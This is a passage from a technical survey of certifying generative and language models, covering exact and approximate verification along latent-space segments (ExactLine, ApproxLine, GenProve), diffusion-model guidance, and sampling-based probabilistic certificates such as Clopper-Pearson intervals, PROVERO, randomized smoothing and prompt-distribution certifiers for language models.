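The cutting rule comes from ExactLine, the method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019). An affine layer maps a segment to another segment, so ExactLine only needs to compute the two new endpoints. The same holds for a ReLU layer if no neuron's input changes sign along the segment, because each neuron then either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero along the whole segment. ExactLine therefore cuts the segment wherever a neuron's input changes sign. If the input is q at the start of the segment and r at the end, with opposite signs, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along.

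Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that assesses loan applicants. From the applicant's age x and income y, in thousands of dollars, it computes

ReLU(−1.7x + y + 3) and ReLU(2x − 1.3y + 3).

Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 at age 20 and expects a steady rise to $50,000 at age 30. Along this line, the input to the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero after one third of the distance. The input to the second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero after two thirds. These crossings, at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7, divide the line into three pieces, and the network is affine on each. The outputs at the four endpoints therefore determine the outputs at every age in between.

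In a deeper network, ExactLine repeats the procedure on every piece, layer by layer. A neuron can cross zero at most once on each piece, so a layer of d ReLUs cuts each piece into at most d + 1, and l such layers give at most (d + 1)ˡ pieces. For three layers of 100 neurons, that is about a million. This is a worst case, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that in practice most ReLUs never change sign along the line. ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

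They also used ExactLine on an ACAS Xu collision avoidance network. On one line of approach, it revealed a stretch of "strong left" advice that a plot of sampled points had missed, inside a longer stretch of "weak left".

A decoder turns the path into many more straight segments than a classifier does. If no ReLU's input changed sign along the path, the decoder would be affine there, and its output would be a cross-fade from the first picture to the second, with both pictures superimposed in the middle. Any departure from a cross-fade requires a bend between segments, so a convincing head turn needs many of them. Mirman and colleagues note that better generative models produce more segments, and suggest thinking of the number as a model's "generative resolution".

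Each endpoint is a full list of neuron values, which means 12,288 numbers for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. At four bytes per number, 100,000 endpoints would take up about 4.9 gigabytes, and the layer before the picture can be several times larger. The graphics card in these experiments had 12 gigabytes of memory.

### How ApproxLine works

ApproxLine keeps a list with two kinds of entry. A segment entry has two endpoints and a weight, with a uniform distribution along the segment. A box entry is a lifted box, stored as a centre c, a list r of each neuron's half-width, and a weight. The algorithm has five steps.

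1. Begin with a single segment of weight 1 from the latent code e₁ to the latent code e₂.
2. For the affine part of a layer, apply Wx + b to both endpoints of every segment. Move the centre of every box to Wc + b and change its half-widths to |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. All weights stay the same.
3. For the ReLU part, cut every segment where a neuron changes sign, divide its weight among the pieces in proportion to their length, and apply ReLU to the new endpoints. Apply ReLU to the lower and upper limits of every box.
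4. If the chain is too long, shorten it with two relaxation operators. The bounding-box operator replaces a segment with the smallest box that contains it and keeps the weight. The merge operator replaces several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all and adds up their weights. If the new box entirely covers another entry, delete that entry and add its weight to the box.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 through the decoder and the detector, then compute the bounds.

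Splitting the weight in proportion to length is correct because an affine map stretches a segment evenly, so a uniform distribution stays uniform on every piece. The method also allows other distributions on the starting segment, such as one that makes all head angles equally likely, but the program then has to store the distribution on each piece as well as its weight. All the experiments use the uniform distribution.

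Let D be the set of outputs that have the property, and let e be the total weight of the parts of segments that lie inside D. The bounds are

l = e + total weight of the boxes that lie inside D,
u = e + total weight of the boxes that meet D.

If linear conditions such as "the score is positive" define D, the program can compute e exactly by cutting each segment where it crosses the boundary of D. Only boxes that straddle the boundary contribute to the width, so their total weight is the unresolved mass.

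The bounds are valid whichever segments go into boxes. The choice affects only the width, the memory and the running time, so Mirman and colleagues could use a simple rule of thumb. Before each convolutional layer (an affine layer that repeats the same small weighted sum across the whole picture), the program looks for chains with more than 1,000 endpoints. It walks along each one and turns segments into boxes until one of three things happens:

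- the chain ends;
- the group covers more than t/k endpoints, where t is the number of endpoints in the whole chain;
- the next segment is longer than the p-th percentile of segment lengths in the chain.

The program then merges the group's boxes into one, leaves the next segment as it is, and starts a new group after it. The parameter p sets the maximum length of a segment that can go into a box, and k limits the size of a group. With p = 0.02 and k = 100, only the shortest 2% of segments can go into a box, and a group in a chain of 10,000 endpoints covers at most about 100 of them. Raising p saves memory but widens the bounds, while raising k makes the groups smaller and the boxes tighter.

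Setting p to 0 turns off relaxation, so the analysis is as exact as ExactLine. Turning the starting segment into a box gives ordinary interval arithmetic. ApproxLine starts with settings that make the analysis nearly exact. If it runs out of memory, it multiplies p by 1.5 and k by 0.95 and starts again, without resetting the time limit. Mirman and colleagues preferred this to starting with loose bounds and refining them, because their runs rarely reached the time limit and only sometimes ran out of memory.

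### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with a decoder whose "pictures" have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The decoder has already turned the latent segment into a chain through the points

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2).

The four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. They are shares of the original latent segment and need not match lengths in the picture. For example, the second segment is much shorter than the first but has the same weight, because the picture changes more slowly along that part of the path.

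The detector's first operation here is a ReLU on both pixels. The first and third segments cross x₁ = 0 at their midpoints, so each splits into two halves of weight 0.1. ReLU then moves every point with a negative x₁ onto the line x₁ = 0. The result is six pieces. The last column shows how much of each piece's weight satisfies a test I added, x₂ > x₁ + 1.5.

| Piece | From | To | Weight | Weight with x₂ > x₁ + 1.5 |
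|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| 2 | (0, 2.5) | (0, 3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 3.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (0, 3.5) | (0, 4) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | (0, 4) | (1, 4.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | (1, 4.5) | (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The first five pieces are short and close together, so the example merges them into one box. The box covers x₁ from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 2 to 4.5, and has weight 0.6. The list now has two entries instead of six.

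The first test, x₂ > x₁, is the easier one. Everywhere in the box, x₂ is at least 2 and x₁ is at most 1, so the whole box passes and contributes 0.6. On the sixth piece, x₂ − x₁ falls linearly from 3.5 to −1.5 and reaches zero 70% of the way along, so the piece contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Both bounds therefore equal the exact probability, 0.88. The relaxation loses no precision here because the test's boundary does not pass through the box.

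For the harder test x₂ > x₁ + 1.5, the sixth piece contributes 0.16. The box now contains both points that fail, such as (1, 2), and points that pass, such as (0, 4.5), so its weight of 0.6 is unresolved and the bounds are [0.16, 0.76]. The exact probability in the table is 0.727.

Merging pieces 2, 3 and 4 instead would have avoided the loss. All three lie on the line x₁ = 0, so the box around them has no width in the x₁ direction and passes the test as a whole. With pieces 1, 5 and 6 still exact, the list has four entries and both bounds equal 0.727. But when a program merges pieces in an early layer, it is hard to predict where the test's boundary will fall many layers later, so the program has to use general heuristics such as length.

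### Tests on celebrity photographs

The main experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". Mirman and colleagues reduced the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. Their decoder had 74,128 neurons and their attribute detector had 24,676.

Attribute consistency is the probability that the detector gives the same answer for the picture decoded from e₁ and for a picture decoded from a code e drawn uniformly from the segment between e₁ and e₂. The answer for e₁ is the reference, whether or not it is right. If the first face is bald but the detector classifies it as not bald, high consistency means that it makes the same mistake along most of the path.

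The speed test used 100 pairs of photographs in which both faces had the same 40 labels. The autoencoder, CycleAE, had 32 latent coordinates. It adapts CycleGAN, which translates pictures from one style to another, by replacing one of the two styles with random codes. Each method had 60 seconds per pair and had to bound the average consistency over all pairs and attributes.

| Method | How it computes bounds | Outcome |
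|---|---|---|
| HZono | one zonotope-like convex set | fastest, but proved nothing |
| Exact | segments only, p = 0 | often ran out of graphics memory |
| Sampling | random codes, 99.99% confidence | often ran out of time |
| ApproxLine | segments and boxes, p = 0.02, k = 100 | mean width below 0.002 in under 30 seconds |

A run that exceeded the time limit or the available memory counted as [0, 1], a width of 1. When Exact finishes, its width is zero apart from rounding, so its mean width is essentially the share of runs that failed. That mean is high because Exact ran out of memory, and it would have been lower on a card with more memory.

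This rule put sampling at an even greater disadvantage. Sampling had to continue until its interval was narrower than 0.002, which can take millions of samples, and then repeat the draw with a fixed sample size. A run stopped after 60 seconds would have had enough samples for a much narrower interval than [0, 1]. The experiment therefore shows that ApproxLine reaches very narrow bounds sooner, but it provides little evidence about how sampling compares when a width of 0.02 is enough.

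One run of ApproxLine covers all 40 attributes, so a single failed pair would have added 0.01 to the mean width. Since the mean was below 0.002, ApproxLine must have finished on all 100 pairs.

The CelebA networks were too large to test more precise convex methods on the graphics card, so Mirman and colleagues trained smaller ones on MNIST digits, where the detector's attribute i meant "this is the digit i". On 100 pairs, Zonotope and DeepZono, the two zonotope methods, were fast but proved nothing. Exact finished every time and gave perfect bounds, although it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine with p = 0.95 and k = 25. Relaxation therefore saves time on networks of this size but is not essential. The main text gives the MNIST decoder 74,128 neurons, the same as for CelebA, but the appendix lists 14,512, so its actual size is unclear.

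### A turning head and an added moustache

To certify a head turn without a second photograph, Mirman and colleagues flipped one photograph horizontally and encoded both versions. Points on the segment between the two codes should decode to the same head at intermediate angles. None of the 40 attributes describes the pose, so the detector's outputs should not change. But a mirror image also reverses the lighting and the parting of the hair, so the angle is not the only thing that changes along the path.

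The test covered four autoencoders: CycleAE and a variational autoencoder, each with 32 and with 64 latent coordinates. In the worst case, a yes-or-no version of ApproxLine, which propagates the same segments and boxes without weights, proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct along the whole path. The other attributes were real failures, because the detector's answer did change somewhere along the path for each of them. The probabilistic version then measured what share of the path was affected, which took 30 to 50 seconds per autoencoder. Of the four autoencoders, CycleAE with 64 coordinates did best.

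The moustache test also started from a single photograph. Mirman and colleagues used 80,000 training pictures to compute the attribute vector m for "moustache", and took the path from the face's code z to z + 2m. They checked whether the other attributes kept their original labels. With ApproxLine, they proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", held along the whole path. "No beard" held along only part of the path, with a probability between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

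The decoder may be responsible for the "no beard" result. Many men with a moustache also have a beard, so the vector may add some beard along with the moustache. In that case, the change in the detector's output would be correct.

Each of these two tests uses one photograph, so the 32 and 30 proved attributes apply only to two paths, and another face might give quite different numbers. The tests show that the method can settle such questions, but they don't show that the detector tolerates head turns or moustaches in general.

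ApproxLine's soundness proof also ignores rounding, so the last digits of its bounds may be unreliable. This is unlikely to matter for bounds such as [0.95, 1], but it may matter for bounds that differ by 0.00006 or less.

### GenProve and a way around the decoder

Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) presented the renamed verifier, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* at PLDI, a conference on programming languages. GenProve still encloses non-convex sets of neuron values, and distributions over them, to give both yes-or-no and probabilistic guarantees. They add age and hair colour to the earlier changes, head turns and moustaches, and describe the networks GenProve handles as realistic. They also present it as linking norm balls and geometric changes to the semantic edits of generative models. GCERT builds on this link when it passes its latent segments to a quantitative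 analysis.

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, doubt that a decoder belongs in the proof. They object that propagating a set through a useful decoder takes too much computation, and that yes-or-no proofs of this kind have been limited to small networks. They add that a poor decoder can make the network under test look better than it is. For example, if the decoder cannot draw glasses, every picture on a path meant to add glasses looks the same, so the verifier certifies that the classifier ignores glasses without testing it on any.

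Hanspal and Lomuscio's alternative splits the classifier into early layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and late layers, which turn the features into a label. They train an invertible network, the encoding head, that maps the features to a latent space, and define the segment or box of codes in that space. To verify the property, they run the encoding head backwards on this set to get a set of features, then check the late layers on those features. They need the decoder only for training and for drawing a picture of any counterexample, not for the proof.

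This makes the proof much shorter, and the computation it needs depends little on the size of the pictures. The set also contains the features of the original photograph, whereas a path through a decoder starts from a reconstruction. But the verifier never analyses the early layers over a set of pictures, so if those layers map a rotated face to features outside the set, the certificate does not cover that face. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that a latent set may miss some of the intended pictures or include unintended ones, and they measure how often this happens instead of ruling it out. Their method also gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability.

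### What a line segment leaves out

A line segment has no volume in a latent space with more than one dimension, so a code drawn from a Gaussian distribution has zero probability of lying on it. A certificate that 99% of the segment has some property therefore places no bound on how often randomly generated faces have it.

*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) uses zonotopes to compute an upper limit on how fast a generator's output can change as its latent code changes. Together with a similar limit for the detector, this limit could extend a certificate from the segment to a tube around it, wherever the detector's score is far enough from zero. But even a tube of radius 0.1 in 32 dimensions has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸ under a standard Gaussian, so the extended certificate would still cover very little of the latent distribution.

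The middle of a straight path may also be untypical. In 32 dimensions, a code drawn from a standard Gaussian usually lies about 5.7 from the origin, while the midpoint between two such codes lies only about 4 from it. Fewer than 1% of random codes are that close, so the decoder was trained on few codes from that region and may produce worse pictures there. One remedy is to follow a curve that stays among typical codes. ApproxLine could handle the curve if it were approximated by short straight segments, since it already works with chains of segments from the first ReLU onwards.

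When a model has only a few inputs, a verifier can cover regions instead of lines. *Generate and Verify* (2020) aims to prove that a perception network's estimate stays within a stated error of the true value on every picture that a generative model produces over an interval of its latent space. The generative model's inputs describe the state of a physical system, so a counterexample directly identifies a dangerous situation. The car-view benchmark in the 2026 verification competition is similar, and its queries also have yes-or-no answers. Neither gives probability bounds for a face generator that draws 32 or more coordinates at random.

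The ApproxLine experiments also use small images, and their networks consist of affine layers and ReLUs. Exact splitting depends on these layers, because a smooth activation function bends a segment into a curve.

### Diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model produces an output by starting from random noise and applying a denoising network many times. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) applied sound verification to small diffusion models and to GANs. These models generate paths for a vehicle or a drone instead of pictures. The property is a formula in signal temporal logic, which expresses statements about time such as "always stay away from the walls" or "eventually reach the goal and remain there".

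Many diffusion models add fresh noise at every step. Giacomarra and colleagues removed this noise after training, so the output depended only on the starting noise, and they limited the process to six steps. An ordinary verifier can then analyse the six runs of the denoiser as one deep network.

They aim to change the model so that the property always holds. Their program searches for a latent code whose path satisfies the formula by a wide margin and puts a small box around it. A verifier based on linear bounds then checks that every code in the box gives a valid path. Interval arithmetic proved too loose to be useful here. If the check succeeds, the program enlarges the box and checks again. After building several separate boxes this way, it samples new codes only from inside them, in proportion to the codes' original probability.

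The altered model satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 8% to 47% of paths from the original GANs, depending on the task. In one task, every training path avoided the obstacles, but only 11% of the trained GAN's paths met the full requirement. Searching for a good code by gradient ascent raised the share of paths satisfying the formula to between 72% and 100%, but this method provides no proof.

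The boxes also give a quantitative certificate for the original model. Every code in them leads to a valid path, so their total probability is a lower bound l on the probability that the model generates a valid path. In practice this bound is almost zero. For a two-dimensional maze with 17 time steps, the diffusion model's latent space has 34 coordinates. A box that extends 0.05 from its centre in each coordinate has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁷.

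Enlarging the boxes is slow because each new size needs another check, which took about two minutes for a GAN and about two hours for a diffusion model. The boxes start at 0.01 from the centre and grow in steps of 0.005, so reaching 0.05 takes nine checks, or about 18 hours for the diffusion model. Giacomarra and colleagues could not verify a diffusion model for their only three-dimensional task, a drone flying through a city, because the model needed more latent coordinates and more denoising steps. Diffusion models for pictures have far more latent coordinates and network layers.

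ExactLine's argument would also apply to a diffusion model that adds no noise during sampling, if the denoiser used only affine layers and ReLUs. Each denoising step combines its input linearly with the denoiser's output, so a segment of starting noise would again become a chain of segments. But each step can split every piece again, so the bound on the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps. Many denoisers also contain operations that are not piecewise linear.

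That last problem also affects flow models. A normalising flow turns noise into data through a series of invertible layers. A common type, the affine coupling layer, leaves part of its input unchanged and uses that part to compute scale factors and shifts for the rest. The layer multiplies two quantities that may both vary along a segment, which bends the segment into a curve. Hanspal and Lomuscio note that standard verifiers do not support this layer. To use it in their encoding head, they replaced the computed scale factors with fixed ones, which made the layer no more expressive than an ordinary affine layer.

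Some recent guarantees involve diffusion models but apply to something else, such as a physical system. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) trains a diffusion model to predict which states a system may reach at each time step, then uses separate data to decide which states to include in the predicted set. With confidence 1 − δ, the set misses at most a share α of the system's states at every time step. These statistical bounds describe how well the set covers the system's states. They aren't derived from the diffusion network's layers and prove nothing about the samples it generates.

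## Certificates computed from samples

Anyone who can run a model can bound the probability that its outputs have a property, without analysing the model's layers. They draw inputs from μ, use a property detector to check each output, and count how many have the property. The bounds are statistical, so an unlucky sample can make them wrong, but the method works for diffusion models, language models, and models whose weights are secret.

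### From a count to an interval

Suppose x of n independent runs produce an output with the property. Each run succeeds with probability p, so x has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains the values of p that fit the observed count. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define it as follows for confidence 1 − α:

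- l is the value of p at which x or more successes would have probability α/2;
- u is the value of p at which x or fewer successes would have probability α/2.

If no run succeeds, l is 0, and if every run succeeds, u is 1.

Before the runs start, the chance that the interval will miss p is at most α, whatever p and n are. Afterwards, no one can tell from the interval alone whether it missed. If someone publishes 20 independent certificates at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 64%.

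The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for a failure rate after 1,000 runs.

| Failures | Interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0.0037] |
| 1 | [0.00003, 0.0056] |
| 10 | [0.0048, 0.0183] |
| 500 | [0.469, 0.531] |

If only the upper bound on the failure rate matters, it can use the whole 5% error probability. With no failures in n runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which is 0.003 for a thousand runs.

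Narrow intervals take far more runs. To get an interval of width w, we need about

n = 4z²p(1 − p)/w²,

where z is 3.89 for 99.99% confidence. A width of 0.002 takes about 3.8 million runs if p is near 0.5 and about 0.7 million if p is near 0.95. Sampling had to meet this standard in the comparison with ApproxLine. A width of 0.02 takes a hundredth as many runs.

The formula contains no term for the number of layers, parameters or latent coordinates, because each run contributes only a yes or no and the distribution of the count depends only on n and p. A sample only has to represent the latent space, whereas a partition into boxes has to cover it, so the number of boxes can grow very quickly with the dimension. Network size still affects the time per run. At one second per response, 3.8 million responses from a large language model take 44 days on one machine.

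Sampling works poorly for rare failures. If a model fails once in a million runs, a thousand runs will almost certainly contain no failure, and the interval will be the same as for a model that never fails. Measuring that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs. Nazeri and colleagues ran into this problem with language models. They gave each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per test, and their samples contained no harmful response. The 95% intervals all started at 0 and ended between 0.038 and 0.284, depending on the prompt and settings.

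The interval is also valid only if the tester fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the interval looks good has many chances to get a misleading one, so the stated confidence no longer holds.

### Stopping early with PROVERO

Often a user only needs to know whether a failure rate r is below some limit θ. If r is far from θ, a few samples settle the question, but nobody knows in advance how far away it is. PROVERO, the tool that Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, tries quick tests before slow ones. Its user sets the limit θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ, and gets two guarantees:

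- if r ≤ θ, the answer is "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if r > θ + η, the answer is "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

If r lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is possible, so a "yes" is evidence only that r is at most θ + η.

With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, one test distinguishes r ≤ 0.03 from r > 0.06, and another distinguishes r ≤ 0.15 from r > 0.25. Each test needs few samples because its two values are far apart. If r is 0.3, the second test shows that r exceeds the limit θ, and PROVERO stops. If neither test settles the question, PROVERO moves the values closer to θ and tests again. To keep the total chance of a wrong answer below δ despite repeated testing, it divides δ by the largest number of tests it could run. In this example PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, compared with 55 million for the direct estimate that Baluta and colleagues use as a baseline.

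PROVERO's advantage over the baseline is inflated because the baseline uses a loose formula. On small digit classifiers, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO took about 80,000 samples per image, and the baseline took 687 times as many. But an ordinary binomial test gives the same two guarantees with 10,600 samples, answering "yes" if at most four fail.

PROVERO assumes only that the samples are independent and that it can run the network. It also works on randomised networks as long as no run uses results from an earlier one, which rules out a chatbot that remembers previous conversations.

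Baluta and colleagues tested their tool, PROVERO, on 38 image classifiers with up to about 50 million neurons, drawing random points from norm balls around images. On VGG16, one of the larger networks, a verdict took about 660,000 samples, or roughly half an hour per image. ERAN, a yes-or-no verifier based on abstract interpretation, ran out of time on all five of the large networks. However, a proof from ERAN guarantees that no perturbation changes the label, while a "yes" from PROVERO with θ = η = 0.001 allows up to one perturbation in 500 to change it.

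Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest ball in which PROVERO still returned "yes", and compared its radius with the smallest perturbation that an attack needed. The average correlation was 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another. Random sampling therefore gives some information about an attacker's chances, at least when comparing one image with another. However, the correlation was only 0.39 for one network, and even a high correlation does not limit what an attacker can find.

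### Using the size of each change

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) applies random rotations, shifts, blurs and other semantic changes to one image and bounds the probability that a classifier's label changes. It uses how close the label came to changing as well as whether it changed, while a count records only the latter.

Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original image. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability when the image is altered at random. The label cannot change while Z is below d, so Pr[Z ≥ d] is an upper bound on the failure rate. The Chernoff-Cramér inequality then gives

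Pr[Z ≥ d] ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td) for every t > 0,

where E stands for the average over all random changes. If Z is usually far below d, the right-hand side can be tiny.

The true average is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from 200 altered copies. An estimate that is too low would make the bound false, so CC-Cert repeats the calculation 30 times, keeps the largest result and divides it by 0.9.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got 91.2% of the unaltered test images right. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, CC-Cert certified a failure rate below 10⁻¹⁰ for 64.6% of the images in a random test sample, using 6,000 rotated copies per image. If none of the 6,000 copies caused a failure, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.0005. Reaching 10⁻¹⁰ with that method would take about 30 billion copies without a failure.

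The difference comes from the theorem's assumption that e^(tZ) has a distribution with a longer tail on the right and a standard deviation roughly equal to its mean. Suppose that one rotation in 100,000 flips the label while all the others leave the class probabilities unchanged. There is a 94% chance that 6,000 copies contain no such rotation, in which case CC-Cert would report a failure rate of practically zero. For large t, the standard deviation here is about 300 times the mean, so the assumption is false, but it is impossible to tell from a sample that misses the rare rotation. The proof also treats t as fixed, while the program tries 500 values on each sample and keeps the best.

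CC-Cert's bounds therefore depend much more on assumptions than a Clopper-Pearson interval does. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still uses the procedure to certify compressed networks. Pautov and colleagues leave open the worst case, in which an attacker picks the angle.

### Smoothing a model whose output is not a label

Randomized smoothing does cover an attacker, but it changes the model. As in TSS, the smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of its input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the leading class wins a share p of the votes at x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the share is still at least

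Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most v. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this step as converting a probability under noise into a deterministic guarantee over an ℓ2 ball. The confidence level enters because p has to come from a sample.

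*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended the idea to outputs such as images, which cannot be chosen by a vote among classes. The method needs only a way to measure the distance between outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the centre of that ball.

To see why the result is stable, let R be the radius of a ball around the centre for x that would still contain more than half of the outputs if the input moved by r. When r = σ, a ball that holds 84% of the outputs at x is large enough, by the formula above. If the input moves by r to x′, the smallest ball for x′ holds at least half of the new outputs, and its radius is at most R. The two balls' shares of the new outputs add up to more than 100%, so the balls must overlap and their centres are at most 2R apart. Finding the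 smallest ball exactly is hard, so in practice Kumar and Goldstein return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3R.

An experiment applied the method to BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 latent numbers into a 128-by-128-pixel picture. Distance was measured perceptually, by comparing the internal values that two pictures produce in an image-recognition network. With this measure the limit grows to 10R. Latent changes of length up to 0.05 were certified with 99% confidence. If the latent codes are roughly standard Gaussian, a typical one has a length of about 11, so the certificates cover only very small changes.

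The guarantee applies to the smoothed generator, not to BigGAN itself, which may still produce a very different picture when its latent code changes slightly. To get the guarantee, an operator has to run BigGAN thousands of times for every picture. A small perceptual change also doesn't show whether the first picture had the desired property.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) return to voting, this time for models that receive an image and a text prompt and answer in text. They add noise to the image and keep the prompt fixed. Hardly any two answers would agree if every wording counted as its own class, so a property detector, usually another language model, sorts the answers into groups before the vote. It can label them harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's list of permitted actions, or group answers that mean the same. The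 largest group wins the vote.

The detector makes mistakes, so the share q of answers that it calls harmless may differ from the true share p. If it errs at the same rate ε on harmful and harmless answers, the earlier correction for an imperfect judge becomes

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

If the lower bound on q is 0.90 and ε is 0.05, the lower bound on p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues also prove that if ε is unknown but below one half, a lower bound on q above one half is valid for p without correction.

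Both results depend on the errors being symmetric. Suppose only 30% of the answers are harmless, and the detector labels all of these harmless, along with 40% of the harmful ones. It then labels 58% of the answers harmless, so the vote is "harmless" even though most answers are harmful. The detector's overall error rate is 28%, well below one half.

Even with a perfect detector, the certificate guarantees only that "harmless" keeps its majority for every image within the radius, so near the edge almost half of the individual answers could be harmful. A stricter guarantee, that at least 99% of the answers stay harmless when the image moves by σ, requires about 99.96% to be harmless before it moves. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed function in the moderation setting returns a verdict, whereas the original model returns text.

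All these methods need many runs per input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time these runs take the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Seferis and colleagues put the usual number of samples at 10,000 to 100,000 and argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of that is often enough. A calculation supports the hundredfold reduction. If 90% of the noisy copies agree, 100,000 samples certify a radius of about 1.26σ at 99.9% confidence, and 1,000 samples still certify about 1.11σ.

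### Language models over distributions of prompts

Smoothing certifies the neighbourhood of one input. To learn how a language model behaves across a type of request, one can define a distribution over prompts and sample from it. Each run draws a prompt and a response, and p is the probability that the response has the property, averaged over the prompt distribution.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such specifications. The paper also describes several earlier certifiers, including one for bias (Chaudhary and others, 2024), one for knowledge comprehension (Chaudhary and others, 2025) and one for risky conversations (Wang and others, 2025). These certifiers all draw independent prompts, count the desirable responses and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, and they differ mainly in the prompts they use.

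| Certificate | What the prompt distribution contains | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | comparable prompts about different groups, with random jailbreaks (text meant to defeat safety training) | unfairly different responses |
| Knowledge comprehension | questions built from linked facts, on general or medical topics | a wrong answer |
| Conversations | sequences of related questions that invite harmful answers | a harmful answer in any turn |
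| Lumos, driving | road scenes from a vehicle's point of view, such as right turns in the rain | incorrect or unsafe advice |
| Lumos, privacy | adversarial prompts about private email information | revealing the information |

The certificate for conversations uses such a distribution. It starts from a graph in which every node is a question that invites a harmful answer, and an edge joins two questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph, without repeats, supplies the questions for one conversation, so each question follows naturally from the last. At every turn, the model's input includes the whole conversation so far. A conversation fails if any answer is harmful, so the certified failure rate is higher than the rate of harmful answers. If each of five answers were independently harmful with probability 5%, 23% of the conversations would fail.

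The certified rate also depends on how the graph was built. A question with many similar neighbours lies on many paths, so it comes up more often when paths are drawn uniformly than when questions are. Adding ten paraphrases of one question can therefore change the rate even if the model stays the same. Because the program chooses the path without using the answers, the certificate does not cover a person who adapts each question to the last reply.

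Using Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that accepts images, responds incorrectly or unsafely with probability at least 90% in scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also found, with 95% confidence, that the language model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given their adversarial prompts.

A small sample can prove that failures are common. If every response is unsafe, 36 prompts are enough for a two-sided 95% interval with a lower end of 90%. Proving that a model is safe takes many more prompts. An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate requires about 3,000 prompts without a single failure, and it applies only to the distribution those prompts came from. A high failure rate under adversarial prompts also doesn't measure how often ordinary users see a failure. If one in 10,000 conversations resembles the adversarial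 ones and 30% of those fail, they add only three failures per 100,000 conversations.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that sampling gives the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, because methods that analyse the network itself scale badly and need access to its weights. Their claim is plausible for a broad distribution of prompts and a proprietary model, but too strong for a single prompt, since their own privacy experiment uses BEAVER, a deterministic verifier, to bound the probability for each prompt.

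### Estimates that carry no guarantee

A certificate computed from a realistic number of samples gives almost no information about behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. Several projects instead estimate the probability of such rare behaviour. According to Nazeri and colleagues, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and others, 2025) estimate how often prompts drawn from a dataset lead to harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell and others, 2026) uses importance sampling with unsafe versions of a model. Nazeri and colleagues state that none of the three has a theoretical guarantee of accuracy.

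Importance sampling draws responses from a distribution Q in which harmful ones are common, then weights them to correct for the difference from the original model. If P(y) is the original model's probability of response y, each harmful draw counts as P(y)/Q(y) and each harmless draw as 0. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of a harmful response, provided that Q can produce every harmful response that P can. If Q is an unsafe model, a few hundred draws may be enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

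The estimate can miss harmful responses that Q rarely produces. Suppose one kind has probability 10⁻⁶ under the original model and 0.5 under the unsafe version, while another has probability 10⁻⁵ under the original and 10⁻⁷ under the unsafe version. A run of ten thousand draws from the unsafe version has about a one in a thousand chance of including the second kind. The estimate will therefore almost always be near 10⁻⁶, although the true probability is eleven times higher, and repeated runs will agree with each other.

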